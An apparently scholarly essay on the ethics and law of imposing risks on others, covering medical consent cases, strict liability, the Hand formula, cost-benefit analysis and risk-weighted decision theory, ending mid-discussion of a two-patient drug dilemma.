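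Patients accept risks too, but they depend on doctors to tell them how large those risks are. John Bolam entered a London psychiatric hospital with depression in 1954, according to *A responsible body of medical men* (2021) by MDDUS, which defends doctors against negligence claims. Staff gave him electroconvulsive therapy without giving him a muscle relaxant or holding him down, and he broke bones. Doctors disagreed about both precautions, and many thought that restraints could make fractures more likely. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", and the jury found for the hospital.

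This is a sensible way to judge a disputed technique, because jurors can't easily work out which group of doctors is right. But Bolam also complained that nobody had warned him of the danger, and British courts came to apply the same test to warnings. A patient's right to hear about a risk then depended on whether enough doctors thought patients should be told.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court abandoned that approach. Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, even though Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician said that the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small, and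 that if she told diabetic women about the problem, they would all ask for a cesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. During the birth, the baby's shoulders got stuck and he went 12 minutes with too little oxygen or none. He has cerebral palsy.

The dispute was partly about how to describe the risk. The lower courts had looked at the chance of grave injury to the baby, which was under 0.1% for cerebral palsy or death. The Supreme Court looked at the 9–10% chance of the emergency, which could involve frightening procedures and injure the mother even if the baby was unharmed.

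Under *Montgomery*, doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The second condition comes from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye. The risk of losing sight in the other mattered much more to her than it would to most people. The *Montgomery* court added that whether a risk is material can't be decided by percentages alone, because it also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what the patient hopes to gain from treatment.

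The court's main objection to the old test was that disagreements about warnings aren't really medical. Doctors may differ about warnings because they disagree about how much respect they owe their patients. Lady Hale, one of the judges, thought the obstetrician's view of cesareans looked like a judgment that natural birth is morally preferable. Once patients have the facts, they can apply their own values, even if the doctor finds their choice unwise. Patients aren't always choosing only for themselves, however. Montgomery would also have been deciding for her baby.

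Doctors still have some control over which treatments they discuss with patients. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a man who died of a cardiac arrest the day after he left the hospital. His family argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs as a possible treatment. The court held that she only had to discuss treatments she considered reasonable, provided that a responsible body of doctors would support her view. It feared that a wider duty would confuse patients and encourage defensive medicine. The family's lawyers made the fair point that a doctor's idea of a suitable treatment can itself contain a value judgment that the patient might not share.

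### Paying even when careful

For some dangerous activities, a court can hold the imposer liable without deciding whether their judgment was reasonable. Two English mill owners, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors found old, filled-in mine shafts under the site and failed to take proper care, but the owners knew of no weakness. The water broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring coal mine. In 1868 the House of Lords, in *Rylands v Fletcher*, held the owners liable. It approved the rule that someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth said that such a person is responsible "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

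Lawyers call this strict liability. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) describes the modern American version, which applies to uncommon activities that are highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

Suppose a builder can clear rock by blasting or with a machine that costs $2,000 more per job. Even with every reasonable precaution, each blast has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $5 million of damage to nearby houses, or $5,000 on average. Under a negligence rule, a careful builder pays for none of the damage, so blasting is $2,000 cheaper. Under strict liability, the builder pays for the damage, so blasting costs $3,000 more than the machine on average, and a builder who knows the odds will use the machine. Shavell points out that strict liability also encourages precautions that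 a court could hardly check, such as replacing an old crane before anyone could prove that it needed replacing.

If the builder sincerely believes that the chance is one in a million, he expects to pay $5 per blast and keeps blasting. He will have to pay for any damage, even if his belief was reasonable, but until damage occurs, the danger to the neighbors depends on what he believes. Strict liability lets people who impose risks act on their own beliefs as long as they pay for any damage. That may be acceptable to people whose windows could break, but much less so to people who could be killed.

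Shavell thinks American courts are wrong to exempt common activities from strict liability. Strict liability can apply when one person in a town does something that seriously endangers the neighbors, but not once many people do the same thing. A single company's gas pipelines can count as common because they are so widespread. Shavell traces the exemption to the advisers who wrote the first Restatement of Torts in 1938, and finds no other country that limits strict liability this way.

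Shavell rejects the argument that common activities should be exempt from strict liability because people mostly impose the risks on each other. That argument fits two drivers who collide, and Shavell does not propose strict liability between them, but it doesn't fit a driver who hits a pedestrian. Legal scholars have also proposed extending strict liability to new technologies, including AI, as Henson (2024) does in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*.

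### When money can't repair the harm

Courts have settled the question Menlove raised by holding that an honest belief that something is safe is no defense to a negligence claim. A judge or jury decides how much care whoever imposed the risk should have taken, but normally only after the harm has occurred, and the main remedy is money.

Damages are a weak remedy when the victim dies. Keating (2003) notes in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* that American courts have never made wrongdoers pay for what a lost life was worth to the person who lost it. Relatives can recover some of their own losses, but nobody can compensate the dead. Someone who risks killing people therefore has too little financial incentive to be careful, even though death is the worst harm. Strict liability has the same problem, because it changes when someone who imposes a risk must pay, but not how damages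 value a life.

Liability also deters too little when an accident could cause more damage than the company can pay for. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $1 million. Even a company that knows the odds perfectly and cares only about money would spend far too little on safety. Compulsory insurance could reduce the gap, but an insurer can also run out of money, and a big enough catastrophe may leave no court to hear the claim.

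Keating concludes that regulators have to control such risks before anyone gets hurt. Some American safety statutes require companies to eliminate every "significant" risk of devastating injury, and others make an exception where doing so would cripple the industry. Under both kinds of statute, somebody has to decide in advance which risks are significant. By contrast, Menlove's jurors, most of whom probably knew something about hay, could decide with the burned cottages as evidence.

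## How to weigh one person's harm against another's benefit

Regulators who act before anyone gets hurt have to compare a danger to some people with a benefit to others. They can measure both by people's preferences, usually by how much people would pay. Or they can use an objective scale on which some interests, such as staying alive, count for more than others, however strongly anyone feels about them. The choice matters less when only property is at risk, because the harm and the benefit then both have a market price.

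### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide who should pay for the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug had adjusted the barge's ropes badly, and it broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had left 21 hours earlier and later made up an excuse.

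Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if B is less than P × L.

Suppose a loose barge would do $50,000 of damage and keeping a bargee aboard costs $20 a day. If the barge has a 1 in 500 chance per day of breaking loose in a crowded harbor, the expected damage (P × L) is $100 a day, so the owner should pay the $20. The owner need not pay it in a quiet harbor where the chance is 1 in 10,000, because the expected damage is only $5 a day. The *Anna C* lay in a busy wartime harbor, where tugs were constantly moving barges. The court held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

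Under the formula, owners must count damage to other people's boats as if the boats were their own. Economists interpret reasonable care in general this way. Their reasonable person acts like a single rational person who bears both the costs and the benefits of a precaution, as Keating (2003) explains in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*. This seems right for barges and flour, because money can make up for their loss.

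### What people would pay for safety

Cost-benefit analysis extends Hand's comparison to all the costs and benefits of a policy. Analysts add precautions one step at a time and stop when another dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Suppose a smelter releases a carcinogen over a town of 100,000 people, who neither work at the smelter nor buy its metal. The figures below cover the residents' whole lifetimes.

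| Measure | Total cost | Expected deaths | Each resident's chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Basic filter | $100 million | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Advanced filter | $300 million | 5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Closing the smelter | $2 billion | 0 | 0 |

To compare these costs with the deaths, an analyst needs a price for a death. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested treating a lower chance of dying as a "consumer choice", something people buy. If each of the 100,000 residents would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Analysts call this amount the value of a statistical life. According to *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (Driesen, 2011), regulators have derived such values from the extra wages that workers accept for dangerous jobs.

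If each death is valued at $5 million, the basic filter prevents $400 million of harm and costs $100 million. The advanced filter would prevent 15 more deaths, valued at $75 million, but would cost another $200 million. The analyst therefore recommends the basic filter.

But how much people would pay depends on how much money they have. In a rich town where each resident would pay $200 to remove the same 1 in 100,000 chance, a death counts as $20 million. Preventing 15 more deaths is worth $300 million, so the analyst recommends the advanced filter. In a poor town where each resident would pay only $10, a death counts as $1 million. Even the basic filter would cost $100 million and prevent only $80 million of harm, so the poor town gets no filter, although the fumes are just as deadly there. A regulator can avoid this by using one average value for everyone, but that value is a common standard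 and no longer measures what each town's residents prefer.

The result also depends on who has to pay whom. If the smelter has a right to pollute, the residents have to buy clean air and can't offer more than they own. If they have a right to clean air, the smelter has to buy their permission, and people often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *Between absolutism and efficiency* (2019), Keating points out that someone with such a right could refuse to sell it at any price. An analyst therefore has to decide who has the right before using anyone's preferences to price the risk.

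### A choice among many people

Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, accepts that weighing costs against benefits makes sense for one person. A car buyer, for example, can ask whether an accident-avoidance system is worth more than whatever else the money would buy. But Keating also imagines a driver who wants the danger of climbing the mountain K2 without the effort, so he fits an external gas tank to his car that could make even a minor collision fatal.

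A cost-benefit analyst would combine the driver's thrill and the expected losses of the other people on the road into one total, just as the driver might weigh the thrill against his own danger. Keating objects to extending this reasoning from one person to many. When one person gives something up to gain something else, the person who bears the loss also gets the gain. In the smelter town, the 20 people who die despite the basic filter get nothing from the $200 million that somebody else saved by not buying the advanced one.

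Keating's other main argument is that serious physical harm has priority over ordinary benefits. *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* defines harm as an impaired condition, such as blindness, chronic pain or a lost limb. Such conditions damage a person's capacity to pursue almost any aim, and few benefits improve that capacity as much. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination, for example, is indispensable to a tennis champion but of little use to a law professor.

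This would explain why we may break a drowning man's arm without asking him if that is needed to save his life, but may not break it to inject him with a serum that would make him a genius. It would also explain why a firm may bankrupt a competitor by making a better product but may not break the competitor's finger, even though most people would rather have a broken finger than go bankrupt. A consequentialist can explain the second case by pointing out that competition benefits customers and breaking fingers doesn't. The first case is harder to explain that way, at least if the serum would do the man more good than the broken arm would do him harm.

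The priority is not absolute, since Keating accepts the risks that come with farming, building and driving. But it rules out imposing a devastating harm on one person to give small gains to others, however many they are. In Scanlon's example, a man is suffering electric shocks in a transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a match that 500 million viewers are watching. If he would pay his entire savings of $1 million to be rescued, and each viewer would pay one cent to keep watching, the viewers' total would be $5 million, so an analyst who relied only on willingness to pay would leave him there.

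### Urgency and desire

If willingness to pay is the wrong measure, regulators need another way to compare interests. Scanlon's "Preference and Urgency" (1975), which predates his contractualism, proposes that a person's claim on others depends on how urgent the interest is, not on how strongly the person feels about it. A man might give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but other people would still have a stronger reason to help him eat than to help him build it.

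Urgency is objective here because it provides a common standard. Keating quotes Scanlon, who defends it as the best available standard that people "whose preferences diverge" can all accept. The people in the smelter town can agree that everyone needs working lungs, even though they can't agree on how much a monument or a cheaper saucepan matters. Keating applies the same test to children who want to drive powerboats, arguing that we should ask whether they urgently need to, not whether they would pay a lot for it.

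An objective scale can still allow for a person's circumstances, such as already being blind in one eye, because others can recognize these without sharing the person's tastes. But the scale gives less guidance when the interests on both sides are urgent. If closing the smelter would leave its workers without a living, somebody has to compare lost jobs with lost lives, and people who agree that both are urgent may still disagree about which outweighs the other.

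### Three standards of precaution

American law has at least three standards for how far someone who imposes a risk on others must reduce it. Keating calls them the safe-level, feasible and cost-justified standards.

| Standard | Example in US law | When to stop reducing the risk | Result for the smelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe level | Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 | When no significant risk of serious harm remains | Close it |
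| Feasible | Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 | When going further would threaten the industry, or the risk is no longer significant | Advanced filter |
| Cost-justified | Clean Water Act, for limits based on the "best practicable" technology | When another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm | Basic filter |

The last column assumes that a 1 in 20,000 chance of death is still significant, that the smelting industry can afford the advanced filter, and that nothing better exists.

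The Food Quality Protection Act allows pesticide residue on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", with an extra margin of safety for infants and children. Regulators are not allowed to weigh the cost to farmers. Keating defends this rule by arguing that a richer harvest is not comparable to a devastating disease. If the limit left people without enough to eat, the comparison would change, because nutrition is as urgent as health.

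The feasible standard applies to activities that people can't make safe but can't easily give up. Cotton dust causes brown lung disease, and around 1980 an estimated 35,000 current and former American cotton workers had its most severe form. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a general limit of 200 micrograms of dust per cubic meter of air. It knew that some workers would still get sick, but it rejected a limit of 100 because the industry lacked the technology to meet it. For weaving it allowed 750, because mills couldn't get below that even with massive spending.

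An OSHA limit can be feasible even if it bankrupts companies that have lagged on safety, so long as the industry survives. The agency generally treats a limit as feasible if it costs less than 1% of the industry's revenues, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Driesen gives a reason to care more about whether an industry survives a rule than about the rule's total cost. Suppose a rule that prevents one painful death from cancer costs the television industry $10 million. If the industry can recover this by adding $10 to the price of each of a million sets, nobody suffers much. If the cost shuts down much of the industry, 10,000 workers may lose their jobs. A cost-benefit analyst who counts only the industry's spending records $10 million in both cases. An objective standard distinguishes them, because losing $10 is trivial, while long unemployment may be nearly as serious as the harm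 the rule prevents.

### The case for efficiency

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis think the stricter standards are irrational. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues that regulators can't make evidence-based decisions without assessing both costs and benefits. He doesn't always insist on an exact balance. Driesen reports that he favors a more flexible rule that costs should not grossly exceed benefits. Barbara Fried, who argued that contractualists add up harms without calling it that, calls cost-benefit analysis "the only game in town" for judging useful but risky conduct.

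The strongest practical argument is that money spent on one precaution can't pay for another. The advanced filter costs $200 million more than the basic one and saves 15 more lives. If vaccines could save a life for every $2 million, spending the same money on them would save 100. Keating replies that standards of precaution describe what particular people owe to those they endanger. His example is a hospital worker who wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves a shift and developed a severe allergy. The glove manufacturer couldn't answer her claim by donating to cancer research, even if the donation would save more lives.

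That is a good answer for the company but a weaker one for a legislature, which sets the rules for smelters and also funds vaccines. Instead of requiring the advanced filter, the legislature could tax the smelter $200 million and spend the money on vaccines. Keating could object that residents near the smelter would then die for the benefit of strangers. But the people who would die without the vaccines have urgent claims too, so the objection to trading lives for small gains doesn't apply here. Small costs also add up, since a thousand rules that each cost a household $10 would together cost it $10,000.

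Another objection is that precautions have risks of their own. Keating answers with *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), in which a storm brought a power line down onto a telephone wire and the noise injured a woman on the phone. She argued that the power company should have insulated the line or put a wire basket under it. The New Hampshire court rejected both ideas because they could have kept a fallen line live and electrocuted pedestrians. The judges compared the two dangers and chose the safer arrangement without putting a monetary value on either. So a regulator who gives priority to safety can and should take the risks of precautions into account.

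Under the safe-level standard, regulators stop reducing a risk when what remains is insignificant, and under the feasible standard they may stop earlier to keep the industry in business. Critics also object that regulators who refuse to balance costs against benefits have no reason to stop, but Keating thinks this confuses these stricter standards with a ban on all risk. In a 1980 case about benzene, the US Supreme Court held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA must find a significant risk before it can require a reduction.

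These standards do limit the precautions they require, but the limits can be oddly placed. Suppose the smelter's fumes gave each resident only a 1 in 2 million chance of death, and regulators considered this insignificant. A $1,000 repair that removed the risk would prevent 0.05 expected deaths, a benefit of $250,000 if each death is valued at $5 million. The Hand formula would require the repair, but the safe-level standard would not.

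The feasible standard can produce worse results. Masur and Posner (2010) conclude in *Against Feasibility Analysis* that the standard leads to both too much and too little regulation and has no moral justification. Suppose the smelter were the whole industry and so unprofitable that even the basic filter would close it. Suppose also that closing it would cost society only $50 million. Under the feasible standard, the smelter could run without a filter and kill 100 people. A cost-benefit analyst would close it, because preventing those deaths is worth $500 million.

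Driesen replies that Masur and Posner assume what they need to prove, because they define too much and too little regulation by comparing costs with benefits. But this reply doesn't resolve the case of the unprofitable smelter, which looks wrong on Keating's principles too. Keating answers that the feasible standard applies only to activities important enough to justify a significant risk, such as refining petroleum. That excludes the smelter, but only after somebody has judged how much the smelter is worth, which is a judgment about costs and benefits even without dollar figures.

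Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell think such judgments always imply a price. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), they argue that any complete and consistent way of evaluating rules amounts to measuring everything on one scale. A regulator who requires the advanced filter but won't close the smelter is willing to spend about $13 million to prevent a death, but not $340 million. Comparing such figures can reveal rules that cost far more than others per life saved. But the figures don't show that the regulator decided on the basis of price, or that enough cheap saucepans would justify a death.

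Kaplow and Shavell also argue that the law should usually aim for efficiency and leave redistribution to taxes. This partly answers the worry about wealth, since a government could give the poor town money and let its residents decide how much safety to buy, but it couldn't compensate the people killed by the fumes.

Some people who reject efficiency as the main test still give it a limited role. Saner (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, thinks limits on serious risks shouldn't depend on anyone's particular values, but that efficiency can help settle borderline cases. In one such case, a company stores explosives near a businessman's office, and the risk is too large to dismiss but too small to forbid. If a concrete box costing a few hundred dollars would make the explosives much safer, Saner suggests that the company should buy it and the businessman should pay part of the cost.

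### When the same people gain and lose

Keating's objection is weaker if the people who breathe the fumes also get the money. Suppose the town's 100,000 residents own the smelter equally and would share the cost of any filter. The advanced filter would cost each resident $2,000 more than the basic one and lower each resident's chance of death by another 15 in 100,000. If they value safety at $5 million per expected death avoided, this reduction is worth $750 to each. Requiring the advanced filter would therefore make every resident worse off by their own valuation.

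The poor town's low willingness to pay is also a better reason to skip the filter in this case, because its residents keep the money they save. If they need that money for food or a clinic, an outsider who insists on the filter because lives are priceless would be making them spend it on something they need less. Once the residents have accurate information about the fumes, their own values are a good guide to how much safety they should buy.

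This works well only if the residents are alike. In a real town, a family living downwind might pay $5,000 for the advanced filter, while a healthy person across town wouldn't pay $50. They can't each buy a different amount of clean air. If the town decides by the average amount residents would pay, the downwind family bears a greater risk so that its neighbors can save money, and Keating's objection applies again.

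Even if everyone would gain from a risk, an outsider doesn't automatically have permission to impose it. Saner points out that a person's willingness to run a risk in exchange for a benefit doesn't entitle somebody else to impose it without consent. The residents may choose the basic filter for their own smelter, but a company that wants to build one there can't skip asking them just because it has calculated that they would say yes.

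## Whose attitude to risk should decide

People who agree on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be can still disagree about whether to risk it. Suppose a water company wants to switch a whole town to a new purification process, which has a 99% chance of working and a 1% chance of poisoning the supply. For each resident, poisoned water has a utility of 0, the present water 100 and the improved water 102. The expected utility of the change is 0.99 × 102 = 100.98, slightly more than the present 100. A resident might accept all these numbers and still think the improvement too small to justify a 1% chance of disaster.

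On the standard theory, this resident is irrational if the numbers measure what the outcomes are worth. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that the resident may be just as rational as a neighbor who wants the new process. If so, the company can't settle the matter by calculating correctly, and somebody has to decide whose attitude to risk to follow.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

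Buchak adds a third ingredient to probability and utility, a risk function *r*, which represents how much weight a person gives to better outcomes that may not happen. To find an option's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), list its possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *u*<sub>n</sub>. Let *P*<sub>k</sub> be the probability of getting outcome *k* or a better one. Then

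REU = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *r*(*P*<sub>2</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *r*(*P*<sub>n</sub>)(*u*<sub>n</sub> − *u*<sub>n−1</sub>).

The worst outcome counts in full, because the person is sure to get at least that much. Each improvement on it gets a weight of *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting that improvement. The function must satisfy *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, so worse outcomes get more.

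For a resident whose risk function is *p*², the new process is worth 0 + 0.99² × 102 ≈ 99.97, just under 100, so the resident prefers the present water. With this function, a gamble is worth the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result. The resident is cautious but doesn't think only about disaster, and would accept the change if the improved water were worth 103, which would raise the REU to about 100.95.

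The resident's caution could be explained without a risk function if they valued the improved water at less than 102, but this kind of explanation doesn't work for every case. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) describes a counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the money makes both choices maximize expected utility, because the first requires an 11% chance of $1 million to be worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million, and the second requires it to be worth less.

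A person with the risk function *p*² who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million would make both choices. If $1 million is worth 1, the gamble with the 1% chance of nothing is worth about 0.99, less than a guaranteed $1 million. The 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02, more than the 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.0121. Defenders of expected utility can still reply that a person who turns down a guaranteed $1 million and wins nothing also suffers regret, which should count as part of the outcome.

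Buchak's main argument for allowing different risk functions is that people who take chances want both to keep the bad outcomes from being too bad and to have a chance of something very good. No argument shows that everyone must balance these goals the same way. Suppose law school almost guarantees a modest career, while music school offers a 10% chance of a career worth ten times as much. Either choice is reasonable, but choosing music would be unreasonable if the chance of musical success were 1 in 1,000, and choosing law would be unreasonable if it were 98%.

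Risk attitudes matter most for large, one-off risks. A person with the risk function *p*² would prefer $4 to a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing, because the toss is worth only $2.50 to them. But the same person would prefer 100 such tosses to $400, because the tosses together almost always pay close to $500 and are worth about $472 to them. Cautious and daring people can therefore often agree about frequent, small risks, but they may still disagree about a risk such as the poisoning of a town's only water supply, which can't be averaged out over many repetitions.

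### Presuming that strangers are cautious

The company probably doesn't know how cautious each resident is. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) proposes a rule for such cases, the Risk Principle. Under this principle, when you choose for another person, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise presume that they have the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

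Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonizing. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. Suppose relief is worth 10, mild pain 5, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. Heat then has an expected utility of 5, and ice has an expected utility of 4.5. Many people would choose heat for themselves, but it seems wrong to choose it for someone who might not want to take the chance.

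It is uncertain how cautious a reasonable person can be. Buchak speculates that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. With those weights, heat is worth 10 × 1/6 ≈ 1.7 and ice about 4.2. A resident with the risk function *p*² gives the worse half only three times as much weight, which is within that limit. The company would therefore have to presume that residents are at least as cautious as this one and keep the present water.

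It also wouldn't be enough for the company to learn that most residents would take the risk. If most people like chocolate, that is a good enough reason to buy chocolate ice cream for a friend whose tastes you don't know. Buchak thinks a majority's willingness to run a risk is different, because a sizable minority could reasonably object to the risk.

The principle is meant to ensure that nobody can complain afterwards that a reasonable person would have been more careful. But people can also lose out because someone was too careful on their behalf, and Buchak admits not knowing why their complaint should count for less. As evidence that it does, Buchak offers another example. A carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to arrive late because of the repair.

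For imposed risks, part of the explanation may be that the cautious choice usually leaves people as they were. Residents who keep their present water have lost a chance of something better, but the company hasn't put them in danger. This explanation doesn't apply in medicine, where doing nothing can be the riskiest choice, or to people who are already badly off. According to Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Hecht argues that a gamble on someone's behalf can be permissible if it gives them a chance of a minimally decent life.

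Another explanation is that we should treat a person's possible futures like different people. If we should give priority to the worst-off people in a society, perhaps we should also give priority to the worst-off person someone might become. Thoma points out that this argument seems to justify caution even when we know the person would prefer to gamble, which the Risk Principle doesn't allow. In a July 2026 conference talk, Buchak (2026) again defended a close connection between taking risks for one person and distributing benefits among many. She offered a general scheme for both known and unknown attitudes to risk, and several ways to fill it in.

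### When the other person's attitude is known

Thoma distinguishes three positions on choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is known. For example, a patient with a life-threatening condition may have two possible treatments. The first would certainly shorten the patient's life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise would not shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A risk-neutral patient would prefer the second treatment. For a patient with the risk function *p*², the second treatment is as bad as a certain loss of about 3.4 years, so that patient would prefer the first.

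The deferential position requires the chooser to follow the patient's attitude to risk. The permissive position allows the chooser to use any rational attitude, including their own. The required position holds that everyone who chooses for others must use one particular attitude, whatever the patient or the chooser would prefer.

The two main arguments for deferring to a person's own attitude to risk are that it helps determine which gambles are in their interest, and that overriding it fails to respect their autonomy. In *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, Makins defends deference in medicine, where most people already accept that patients should decide how desirable each outcome is.

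But respecting someone's goals may not require respecting their way of pursuing them. Suppose a doctor picks the gamble for the cautious patient, who is lucky and loses no years. If the patient valued security for its own sake, the doctor still took that security away. If caution was only the patient's method of getting more life, the patient got everything they wanted. Thoma compares caution of this second kind to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical heads of lettuce, which nobody else has a duty to follow. When risks are imposed, people often seem more likely to value security for its own sake. People who live below a dam, for example, want it to hold, but they also want to be able to stop worrying about it.

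The philosopher Luc Bovens gives a reason for the permissive position. As Thoma reports, Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even if those people are fully informed and ideally rational. His reason is that someone who will be responsible for the result may refuse to let a terrible outcome "happen on my watch". Thoma replies that if responsibility entitles choosers to use their own attitude to risk, it is unclear why they may only be more cautious than the person they are choosing for, and never more daring.

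Writers, including Buchak, have mostly defended the required position for cases where nobody knows the other person's attitude. But health economists often apply a version of it to everyone. They measure how much people value years in different states of health, usually without involving risk, and then recommend whatever produces the highest expected total value. In effect, they would choose the gamble for every patient, including the cautious one.

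All three positions concern people who choose for someone else's sake. The water company also wants to make money, and the driver at the canal bridge wants to save five minutes. These motives considerably weaken the permissive position. Bovens's appeal to responsibility could justify a company in being more careful than its customers would be, but it doesn't support a driver who wants to judge a danger to the boat crew by his own willingness to take risks. Deference doesn't give the driver much freedom either. Even if he knew that the crew loved danger, he would only know how to weigh their prospects, and he would still need their permission or some other good reason to endanger them.

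### How people choose for others in experiments

In a meta-analysis of 18 studies with 4,784 participants, Pavel Atanasov found that people chose slightly more cautiously for others than for themselves, by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was larger, at 0.33 standard deviations, when the choice could lead to losses, and was not significant when people could only gain. The abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*.

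Whether people take more risks for themselves or for others also depends on the kind of choice. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, gave students dilemmas about physical safety, such as whether to keep an airplane seat next to a passenger with the flu. Students took the risky option 30.5% of the time for themselves but 18.0% of the time for a friend. Other students, asked to predict what a friend would do, expected the friend to take it 32.4% of the time. In dilemmas about dating, students took the risk more often for a friend (77.2%) than for themselves (54.9%).

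Stone and colleagues conclude that people choose for others by following social norms, which favor being cautious on a plane but bold on a dance floor. The researchers picked dilemmas in which an earlier group of students had approved of one option more than the other, so the experiment is better suited to testing this explanation than to measuring how people usually choose for others.

The result is different again for money. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2017) had 110 participants choose between guaranteed sums and chances of winning £100, with some choices determining small real payments. Most participants were cautious with their own money and took more risks for a stranger, which brought their choices closer to those with the highest average payment. The ten who liked to gamble for themselves seemed to take fewer risks for a stranger,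 but they were too few for a reliable test.

Polman and Wu's 2020 meta-analysis, which Thoma quotes, found that people choosing for others shift toward caution in some settings and toward risk in others. It also found that what people chose for others was "relatively unrelated" to what they predicted those others would choose. People don't seem to follow a strong norm of deference, and they don't consistently apply extra caution or their own attitude to risk. Thoma observes that only the permissive position avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their duties when they choose for others.

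That is a weak argument for the permissive position, because people may well fail regularly. The likely reasons for their choices don't help to justify those choices. Atanasov suggests that choosers want to avoid blame for losses. If so, they are cautious partly to protect themselves. A student who follows a social norm may be doing what others approve of rather than what a friend wants. In the experiments by Stone and Batteux, nobody could profit by endangering another person, so we can learn little from the results about how a company would choose.

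### When attitudes differ within a group

A water company can't tailor its supply to each household's attitude to risk, as a doctor can tailor treatment to each patient's. Cibinel (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, describes a dilemma that the philosopher Simon Blessenohl found in choosing for people with different attitudes to risk. Sometimes we must choose either an option that everybody likes less than an alternative, or one that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative.

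Suppose Nora and Luis have the same infection, which is equally likely to be type A or type B. A nurse has one dose each of two drugs. The steady drug gives a benefit of 4 against either type. The uncertain drug gives a benefit of 10 against type A and none against type B. The nurse has already packed the uncertain drug for Nora and the steady one for Luis. Swapping them would cause a short delay that reduces each patient's benefit by 0.1.

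| Nurse's choice | If type A | If type B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the packages | Nora 10, Luis 4 | Nora 0, Luis 4 |
| Swap them | Nora 3.9, Luis 9.9 | Nora 3.9, Luis −0.1 |

Nora has the risk function *p*², so the uncertain drug is worth only 2.5 to her and she prefers a certain 3.9. Luis is risk-neutral, so the steady drug is worth 4 to him and the uncertain one 4.9, even after the delay. Both patients therefore want the nurse to swap their drugs. But whichever type the infection turns out to be, swapping gives each patient the result the other would have had, minus 0.1. A nurse who judged only by the outcomes and didn't favor either patient would refuse.

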